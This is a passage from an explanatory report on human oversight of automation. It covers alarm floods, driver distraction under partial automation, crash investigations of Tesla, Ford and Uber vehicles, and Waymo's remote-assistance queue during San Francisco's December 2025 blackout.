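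Control rooms take this sharing further. A typical crew has several people, written procedures for many faults, and often minutes to respond, while a pilot in a stall has seconds. But the crew's work consists almost entirely of diagnosing faults and keeping track of procedures. If operators' skills fade as pilots' seem to, the crew will be weakened in the skills it depends on most. This is an inference from pilots, and Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment can't test it because their nuclear crews never had to take over from failed automated procedures.

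Extra time also does not correct a wrong diagnosis by itself. The pilots who set off the stall warning ten times could have reconsidered after each of the first nine. Procedures help only if the crew picks the right one, and a crew that has misdiagnosed the cause of a falling pressure may spend 15 of its 20 minutes on the wrong one.

Alarms can also use up the available time. When one fault disturbs many connected systems, each may set off its own alarm, which operators call an alarm flood. Suppose 60 alarms arrive in ten minutes, one every ten seconds, and an operator needs 20 seconds to read and judge each. The operator falls ten seconds further behind with every alarm, so an alarm that arrives after seven minutes gets attention after about 14. Two operators would keep up only if they split the list evenly and agreed who was reading what, and neither would have time left to work out what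 the alarms had in common.

Operators sort alarms by importance instead of reading them in order. Good displays help them do this when the designers knew in advance which alarm would matter. Cockpits have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Sarter and colleagues expect that human pilots will still be needed even with more advanced technology, because some faults will set off too many alerts.

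### Where professionals did better than drivers

Training helped pilots most when the emergency matched one they had practised. All 18 pilots in the 2013 experiment responded correctly to the versions they had practised, and none of the driver experiments described so far had a comparable result for a first takeover. Procedures can also remove the need to decide. When the system that prevents collisions between aircraft orders a climb, the rule for pilots in the NASA slides is "Don't think, just do." A driver facing a blocked lane has no such rule and must choose between braking and swerving.

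The surprised pilots took 4.1 seconds to react and drivers in the literature average 2.7 seconds, but these times do not show which group is faster. Drivers are usually timed from an unmistakable tone, while the pilots were timed from the start of a wind change that took five seconds to reduce the airspeed.

Selection and training improve attention the least. The 747 pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Their attention wandered even though they had thousands of hours of experience, knew that researchers were grading them and were asked every two minutes what they were thinking about.

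## Automated cars in everyday use

Some of the earliest records of takeovers outside simulators come from public roads in California, where the drivers' job was to be ready to take control.

### Test drivers in California

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, occasions when the software gives up control or the driver takes it. *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi, 2019) used reports from 2014 to 2017 to study how quickly drivers took over. The 1.14-second average for real roads comes from these 1,143 takeovers. Liang and colleagues give averages for the four manufacturers that range from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so most of the takeovers must come from companies near the fast end.

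*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) examines the first year of reports. Google's drivers took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control after the car alerted them to a system failure, and Mercedes-Benz's took 0.84. Google's cars disengaged about once every 900 miles and Mercedes-Benz's about once a mile. The nearly equal averages suggest that drivers who are paid to watch for failures do not react more slowly when failures are rare.

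These times are a best case. Dixit and colleagues describe the drivers as formally trained, "constantly alert" and told to take control as often as they felt necessary. Almost all the system failures also happened on city streets. Even so, reaction times rose slightly as each company's mileage grew (r = 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google), which the researchers attribute to growing trust. Mileage accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation, and a change of staff or routes could have produced such a small trend.

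People without this training did much worse in a simulator. In *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019) told 40 people to watch the road, then switched the automation off before an S-shaped bend, warning them only as it happened. The car strayed out of its lane in 69 percent of cases, yet all but one of the drivers called their takeover successful. Half had not seen the warning icon. Drivers' own accounts are therefore poor evidence of how well they handled a takeover.

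### Four weeks with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent volunteers camera-equipped cars for four weeks and asked them to drive as they normally would. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, analysed about 8,600 miles of motorway driving by 29 people in Volvos with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts watched the video and noted when drivers were eating, grooming, handling a phone or operating the car's screen and buttons.

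Volvo updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

| Share of time on such tasks | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, first and second fortnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before the updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| Group B, after an update to lane centring | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
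| Group C, after a further update to warnings | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first spent a smaller share of their time on other tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, but their share with Pilot Assist then more than tripled. Group C spent about a third of its time with Pilot Assist on other tasks from the start.

The increase in groups A and B comes from very little driving. In the second fortnight, group B's ten people drove a total of about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist, so a few long meals could have produced the group's figure. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups did these tasks more often with Pilot Assist than without. Weighting the figures in the table by hours driven gives the opposite result for group A over the whole month, about 11 percent with Pilot Assist and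 14 percent without. For group C the figures are 32 and 17 percent.

The earlier paper *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reported the same growth in distraction, but it used an earlier version of group A's data, so it does not independently confirm the finding. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* summarised the 2021 result as a more than twofold rise in signs of disengagement. Group A's share of time with both hands off the wheel also rose, from 0.5 to 6.2 percent, while group B almost always kept hold of the wheel.

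Group C had different software from the other groups, but its members also drove more on motorways, and their training stressed the system's benefits instead of its limits. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a lot of driving in conditions where the system works well may have led to distraction sooner. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. Someone who wants to eat a sandwich may switch it on for that reason, so the automation may make eating safer, or at least easier, but it is not necessarily the cause of the distraction.

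Other studies of everyday driving had results similar to group C's. Reagan and colleagues cite several in which people using partial automation spent significantly more time looking down or inside the car.

### Learning how to answer the reminders

Drivers also learn what the car will let them do. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people new to partial automation through a month with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only with a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected no hands, it displayed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

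According to IIHS, the volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In roughly half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26 percent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 percent. Over the same period, drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel, and they looked away, did other things and let go of the wheel more often in the seconds around a reminder.

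Drivers usually responded to a reminder within about three seconds, but this is not a takeover time, because they could respond without understanding the traffic. It is unclear whether frequent short lapses are safer than rare long ones. A driver who looks up briefly every ten seconds may catch a slow drift out of the lane but still miss a car that brakes suddenly.

### Crashes with Autopilot in use

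The American regulator NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 that allegedly involved Tesla's Autopilot (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). It excluded 377 because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was inconclusive or Autopilot was not fully engaged. In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died.

Investigators worked out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, five to ten seconds in 40, two to five seconds in 42 and less than two seconds in 8. In 82 percent of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's actions, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78 percent, the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before impact.

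NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged. That is likely in many of the crashes where the hazard was in view for ten seconds, but a driver may see a car well before realizing that it is standing still, as the track experiment by Victor and colleagues suggests. It is impossible to tell from a record of late braking whether the driver was reading a message or watching the road and expecting the car to brake. The review also covers only crashes, not cases where drivers noticed the hazard and braked in time, so the 82 percent is not the share of Autopilot users who fail to respond.

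An earlier stage of the investigation covered 16 crashes at emergency scenes and roadworks. NHTSA reported in 2022 that, on average, the scene would have been visible for eight seconds and Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. Even California's test drivers needed 0.83 seconds just to take control. Fortune (2022) reported that many of the drivers in the crashes had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but did nothing to avoid the collision.

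In another 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver had apparently caused a handover without noticing. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autopilot's steering but left its cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after Autopilot's steering switched off. In the rival systems NHTSA tested, lane centring resumed automatically after the driver steered.

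All of these crashes happened before Tesla recalled its cars in December 2023 over weak controls on driver attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

### What drivers expect the car to do

NHTSA also blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do (The Washington Times, 2024). Ford had measured similar misunderstandings before it launched BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, according to confidential documents described in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

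In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, the equivalent system from General Motors, on a highway in Michigan. Eighty percent did not notice the first signal to take the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings. One in four wrongly believed that if the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, it would steer itself back. In 2019 Ford tested a system it was developing in California, and 60 percent of drivers held the same false belief. When Ford staged an event that required drivers to take over, 10 percent did not respond to the initial prompts.

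A driver who expects the car to correct itself when it drifts out of its lane will probably wait before intervening, which is dangerous because there is little time to act.

Both companies dispute that these results apply to their current products. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that it improved its displays and messages before the launch, and that nearly all test users understood the critical features after one drive. GM said the 2018 study does not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology. These objections are reasonable because the participants were beginners using early versions. But drivers who can explain the system correctly after a test drive may still rely on it too much after months without a failure.

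Some limits are also hard to learn from experience. Jacobs explains in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that, above 62 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not respond to stationary objects, because it might otherwise brake for bridges and road signs. A driver who has seen the car slow down for moving traffic has little reason to expect that it won't slow down for a stopped vehicle. Separate emergency braking may still react, but not always in time.

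Survey evidence on drivers' beliefs is weaker. FAAC's *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation*, a blog post from a company that sells simulators, says that up to 6 percent of people think a nap is acceptable with some driver-assistance features. "Up to" suggests this is the highest figure for any one feature, and people who say a nap is acceptable may never take one.

### Crashes without comparable mileage

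None of this shows whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. Finding out would require comparing crashes per mile with the system on to the crashes per mile the same drivers would have had on the same roads without it.

Reporting rules alone can greatly distort comparisons of crash rates between automated and ordinary cars. Dixit and colleagues calculated one crash per 47,148 miles for Google's test cars and one per 2.07 million miles for ordinary traffic in California. The rate for Google's cars is 44 times as high, but companies had to report even minor scrapes on any road, while the police figures covered only crashes on certain major roads. In nearly all of the test-car crashes, another driver was at fault.

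Tesla's crash figures may be biased in the opposite direction. The company largely learns of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deploys, and only 18 percent of police-reported crashes involve airbag deployment, according to NHTSA. Comparing Tesla's crashes per mile with the rate for all police-reported crashes would therefore make the cars look more than five times as safe as they are. Tesla's own comparison of driving with and without Autopilot avoids this particular error because it counts crashes the same way for both.

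The type of road also affects crash comparisons. Suppose people driving by hand have one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, and do a third of their driving on motorways, for an average of 2.33. If a system raises the motorway rate to 1.5 but people use it only there, comparing its rate with that average makes it appear to cut crashes by 36 percent, although it has increased motorway crashes by half. Researchers cannot assume that all use is on motorways either, since IIHS's *Is automation used where it's intended?* found signs that some people use these systems on roads they were not designed for.

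### The claim that attentive use is safer

Ford maintains that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and cites more than half a billion miles of travel. It has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its automation was suspected to be on, three of them fatal. Three fatal crashes in 500 million miles is one per 167 million, which appears lower than the one death per 108 million miles that Dixit and colleagues give for California. But with only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 57 million to one in 800 million miles, and the two figures cover different roads and years.

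Even if Ford is right about attentive drivers, the system could leave total risk unchanged. Suppose distraction triples the risk of a crash, and the system cuts the risk by 20 percent for attentive and distracted drivers alike. If people are distracted 17 percent of the time by hand and 32 percent with the system, as in group C, then relative to an attentive driver without the system the average risks are

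by hand: 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 3 = 1.34

with the system: 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 2.4 = 1.31.

The extra distraction cancels almost all of the benefit. This example uses invented risks, but it shows why a claim about attentive drivers is not enough to decide whether to sell the system to everyone.

Ford's claim is also hard to refute if investigators infer inattention from the crash itself. To test it, researchers would need camera records of drivers' attention on uneventful trips as well as in crashes, and would have to compare attentive drivers who use the system with attentive drivers who don't. To measure the system's effect on all drivers, attentive or not, a manufacturer could activate it at random in some cars and later in others, then count all crashes above a fixed severity in both groups. The count would have to include crashes soon after the system switches off, because a crash could otherwise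 be recorded as manual driving if the system disengaged automatically one second before impact.

Such a trial could not use deaths as its outcome measure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent reduction, it would need about 350 fatal crashes in the comparison group, which would take nearly 40 billion miles of driving at California's rate. Researchers would have to count milder crashes, which are more common but less completely recorded by manufacturers.

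### Cars that let the driver look away

All of these drivers were supposed to watch the road, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how people in real traffic respond to a takeover request after half an hour of reading. In early 2026, conditional automation was still rare on the American market. The Wall Street Journal reported that Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, described the systems in today's vehicles as driver assistance and told their users "you're driving". According to Jacobs, Ford aims to have a car by 2028 that lets the driver look away from the road.

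Such a car would permit drivers to be distracted, as group C already was for a third of its time with Pilot Assist. In Ford's 2018 test, a flashing light was not enough to get most people's attention, even though they were supposed to be watching the road.

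## Remote operators who serve many machines

A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so when its software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to a remote operator. The robotaxi company Waymo calls this remote assistance. The car usually waits for the answer, often at a standstill, so the operator has more time than a driver who must take over as the car approaches a blocked lane. But one team serves the whole fleet, so a car may wait a long time if every operator is busy.

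In February 2026, about 70 Waymo agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. Interactions "typically last only seconds", according to a letter from Waymo to US senator Edward Markey, quoted by The Verge. The number of requests the cars send is unknown. Markey asked seven companies for this figure and all of them refused to give it, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

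### A queue with 20 operators

A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet, 800 cars share 20 operators, each car sends one request an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The answers take 800 × 30 = 24,000 seconds of work an hour. One operator can work 3,600 seconds an hour, so on average about seven of the 20 are busy and a car rarely has to wait.

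Then something happens across the whole city, and every moving car sends a request every six minutes. The operators can give 40 answers a minute, but 800 moving cars would send 133 requests a minute. Cars stop and wait. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the flow of requests falls until it matches the flow of answers. With M cars moving,

M / 6 = 40, so M = 240.

The other 560 cars are stopped. Operators answer 40 cars a minute, so each waits 560 / 40 = 14 minutes. If all the cars are moving at first, 240 + 560e^(−t/6) are moving after t minutes, so more than 500 are stopped after 15 minutes.

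| Change to the overloaded system | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 560 | 14 min |
| 40 operators instead of 20 | 480 | 320 | 4 min |
| A request every 12 minutes instead of 6 | 480 | 320 | 8 min |
| 400 cars instead of 800 | 240 | 160 | 4 min |
| Answers take 60 seconds instead of 30 | 120 | 680 | 34 min |

Because 20 operators can keep only 240 cars moving, taking half the fleet off the road leaves just as many in motion. A company in this position loses nothing by withdrawing cars early. However, cars returning to the depot may also need answers from the operators.

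### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Shortly before Christmas 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, according to a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote operator a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), which Waymo published three days after the blackout, explains that the company set up these requests as a precaution in its early days.

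Some traffic lights were dark by noon, and Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers began to arrive late. Cars stood at dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking, and Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle. However, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately", as The Voice of San Francisco reported.

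Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. At 8:24 the executive wrote that all the reported locations had been clear since before 7:00.

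Emergency dispatchers also had to wait. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them was on hold for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the blackout, which suggests that at least one car was having problems early on.

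Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. That is difficult if operators deal with each car separately. The invented queue leaves this out, so a real queue could be worse.

### How many stops, and how long

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, or about two for each of the 829 cars in the area. SFCTA wrote in its summary that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure must refer to stops, because it exceeds the number of cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car by hand. SFCTA counted at least 63 such cases.

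The count is a rough measure of the blackout's effect. It includes some stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and leaves out stops shorter than two minutes, such as a car blocking an intersection for 90 seconds. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops happened at dark signals, more than three quarters of the crossings involved no two-minute wait, though the delays on the remaining crossings were enough to block streets.

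The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo's filing gives no durations. At first the company had treated even the number of stops as confidential. Its representatives again declined to give durations at the March hearing. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, complains in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that Waymo still redacts the length of stoppages in its reports to the state.

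Nobody outside the company can work out how much obstruction the stops caused without knowing how long they lasted. The cars stood still for a total of 133 hours if the stops averaged five minutes, or 531 hours if they averaged 20. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to NHTSA, puts the average time to resolve a stall at about 20 minutes. Her figure is for stalls in general and comes second-hand from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

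### Fewer questions or more people

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. In Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a company director says that cars in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but declined to tell the hearing when it would have more capacity to respond.

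Its main remedy is therefore to cut the number of questions. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told reporters that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been allowed to proceed without the extra check. The 7,000 crossings partly support his view, although an unknown number of those cars crossed only after a person confirmed that they could.

Cummings told Reuters, in a report carried by Cyprus Mail, that remote operators are there for when the system does not respond as it should. She said the government should make sure there are backup operators for a catastrophic failure. She and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University want companies to have to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

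Backup staff would be expensive. In the invented example, keeping nearly all 800 cars moving would take more than 60 operators, three times the normal team, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Dropping the check would avoid that cost, but whether it is safe depends on how often operators told a car not to go. If they almost always confirmed the software's choice, the check added little except delay.

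### Later stoppages in 2026

The new rule for dark signals covers only one reason for cars to stop together. On 4 July, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's fireworks. By the end of the show, Waymo cars were blocking traffic lanes on key streets, according to a letter from the mayor quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some had run out of charge. The letter also cites reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff did not work as designed, according to *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including the Super Bowl and World Cup games.

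On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service during heavy rain after cars had stopped on flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). These reports do not establish that remote operators were overloaded on either day. In July, more operators would not have recharged the batteries, but they might have helped clear the lanes sooner.

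Later that week Waymo recalled its cars, partly because of how they handle intersections where someone directs traffic by hand, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. This matters for the remedy for blackouts, because police directed traffic at some of the dark intersections in December. A car that treats every dark light as a four-way stop without checking with anyone could drive against an officer's signals.

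### Getting a picture of one car

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can serve the fan-out. In its simplest form it is

fan-out = 1 + (time a machine runs alone) / (time each answer takes).

If each request takes 30 seconds to answer, one operator can serve at most 121 cars that each run for an hour between requests, but only 13 that each run for six minutes. This calculation assumes that requests never coincide and that the operator can start answering immediately. It also applies to someone responsible for several drones or ships.

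The second assumption is doubtful. A remote assistant who has not been watching the car is out of the loop and has none of the "working storage" that Bainbridge's plant operators built up before their shift. The assistant has to use the data the car transmits to work out where it is, what is around it and what it is trying to do. If this takes an extra 30 seconds, the fan-out for the six-minute cars falls from 13 to 7. In the overloaded queue, the same delay lengthens each stop from 14 minutes to 34. Operators under that pressure have a reason to answer before they understand the scene.

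Watching several vehicles continuously would keep an operator more up to date on each one, but only to a limited extent. Someone who watches ten drones in turn, for two seconds each, sees each one every 20 seconds. If a silent failure must be noticed within six seconds, the operator will look at the right drone in time in about 40 percent of cases. Assistance on request removes the need for constant watching, but it depends on the car detecting that it has a problem. If the car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that error would not trigger a request.

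Operators can also give wrong answers. The report from Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. All seven companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Software could plausibly do this when the advice conflicts with something the sensors detect clearly, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, but it has little basis for rejecting an answer when the car needed a person because the software could not interpret the scene.

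### Answering a question and driving from a distance

Signal delay matters much more for a remote driver than for a remote assistant, because only the driver steers and brakes the car while watching its camera images. The image arrives late, and the command takes more time to travel back. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car travels about seven metres at 50 km/h, or 2.2 metres at 10 mph, between the moment the camera records something and the earliest moment a command could arrive. The driver's reaction time adds to that distance.

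Waymo's remote assistants do not drive the cars, so a signal delay of half a second makes little difference to a stationary car that is waiting 30 seconds for an answer. In San Francisco, the cars waited for minutes because the operators were busy. The scene can change before an answer arrives, but the operator's thinking time usually adds more to that risk than the signal delay does.

Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a corresponding limit for remote assistance. Companies reported average one-way delays of 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 mph, which limits how far the car travels during a delay, but the company gave Markey no delay figures.

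At Waymo, only a US-based response team could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). A passenger can be in danger when the car cannot move. Barmann describes a night in May 2026 when two people smashed the windscreen of an immobilised Waymo with a passenger, Sherman Watson, inside. For about ten minutes, Watson could not get customer service to move the car.

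## What accident investigations found

A stalled robotaxi stays where it is while someone works out what to do, but a moving car, an airliner or a running refinery keeps going, so a failed handover can kill people. Official investigators then use data recorders, video, wreckage and interviews to reconstruct what happened, often to the second.

### Warnings that came too late

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with one employee in the driving seat to supervise it. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its report in 2019.

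The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It did not register that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second at this point so that it would not brake violently for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 3.5 metres from her.

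Even Google's trained test drivers in California needed on average about four times as long to take control as this warning allowed, so nobody could have used it, and for the supervisor it was in effect a silent failure. Video from inside the car showed that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down, while her phone streamed a television programme. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer just before the car struck Herzberg and braked afterwards.

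The investigators concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named her distraction as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. The company had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it had switched off the manufacturer's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. The supervisor did the same kind of job as the drivers in the California records, and her case shows that being paid to watch the road does not ensure attention.

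The one-second delay also mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was too close to stop, but braking hard then would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 16 to 23 mph, depending on how quickly the brakes reached full force. Uber had left this emergency to a person who could not respond in time, even though the car could still have braked to reduce the impact speed.

A driver who responds almost at once can also run out of time. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself under its driver's supervision at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui, China, when it reached roadworks that closed its lane. According to data Xiaomi released a few days later, the car warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver was braking and steering about one second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier two to four seconds after the warning, at about 97 km/h. Three people died.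 Hard braking from 116 km/h to a stop takes 4.6 seconds. This timeline is weaker evidence than the American reports because it comes from the manufacturer, not an investigating authority, and gives times only to the nearest second.

### Two Fords that did not brake

In two crashes in early 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a motorway at night. BlueCruise uses a camera to check that the driver is looking at the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from several recorders in each car.

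| | San Antonio, 24 February, 9:48 p.m. | Philadelphia, 3 March, 3:16 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph (limit 70) | 72 mph (limit 45, in roadworks) |
| Clear view of the stopped car | About 12 s | About 5 s, less if traffic blocked the view |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 s | 4 s on the central screen, 1 s on the road | On the windscreen throughout |
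| How the monitoring software classified the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
| Braking or evasive steering | None by driver or car | None by driver or car |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

Neither car was likely to avoid the crash without its driver's intervention. Ford's cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles at such speeds, and the owner's manual does not mention this. Emergency braking, a separate system, was on in both cars, but Ford told the investigators it would not expect such systems to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence to brake at night and at high speed. In Philadelphia, the car's sensors registered the stopped vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5.

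The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. In the last five seconds, his gaze alternated between the screen, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away 96 percent of the time, in stretches of just under five seconds, and never receive an alert. NTSB calculated that this driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, expects a warning once glances away from the road total ten seconds in thirty, and the count should reset only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

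In theory, the driver had enough time to stop. A car travelling at 75 mph needs about 80 metres to stop when braking hard, a distance it covers in 2.4 seconds at that speed. The second alert came eight seconds before impact, which left him 5.6 seconds to start braking, about twice the average takeover time in the literature. But the alert was only a prompt to look at the road and did not indicate that a car had stopped there.

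A brief look may not have been enough to see that. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched short clips of driving scenes, only 1 percent of which contained a hazard. They missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

A woman driving a Chevrolet by hand had avoided the same stationary Honda between 5 and 15 seconds before the crash, by her own varying estimates. She changed lanes faster than usual but without jerking the wheel, which supports the conclusion that an attentive driver could have avoided the Honda. The NTSB named distraction as the probable cause and attributed it to overreliance on the automation. It cited the automated car's inability to detect the Honda as a contributing factor.

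In Philadelphia, the monitoring camera on the steering column recorded the driver's eyes as facing forward. Its single photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark object that resembles a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The investigators put another person in the same position in an identical car and had him look at a phone held there. The software classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time. Such a system measures the direction of a driver's eyes, and here it could not distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at an object in front of it.

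### Alcohol, speed and the limits of the Philadelphia case

The Philadelphia driver was also drunk. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A later blood test also found cannabis, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken. Drunk drivers hit stationary cars without any automation, so the crash can't show how a sober driver would have handled the same situation.

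Her speed of 27 mph over the limit took away most of her time. If a driver can see an obstacle from 160 metres away, as the shape of this road allowed, the time left to start braking is the viewing time minus the time it takes to cover the stopping distance:

at 71 mph: 5.0 − 2.3 = 2.7 seconds

at 45 mph: 7.9 − 1.4 = 6.5 seconds.

At the speed she was travelling, even a sober and attentive driver with an average reaction time would barely have stopped. She may have had less time than that, because a car just ahead of her could have hidden the stopped vehicles. Its driver swerved around them, then lost control and hit the barriers. The recorder kept only the last two seconds, so the investigators could not determine when that car moved out of the way.

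The NTSB nevertheless found that the Ford driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it. The evidence for this is much stronger at 45 mph than at 71. The driver's phone use is also an inference, since records show no call or text at that moment and nobody could examine the device. The case does firmly establish the fault in the driver monitoring, because investigators reproduced it with a sober person in a parked car.

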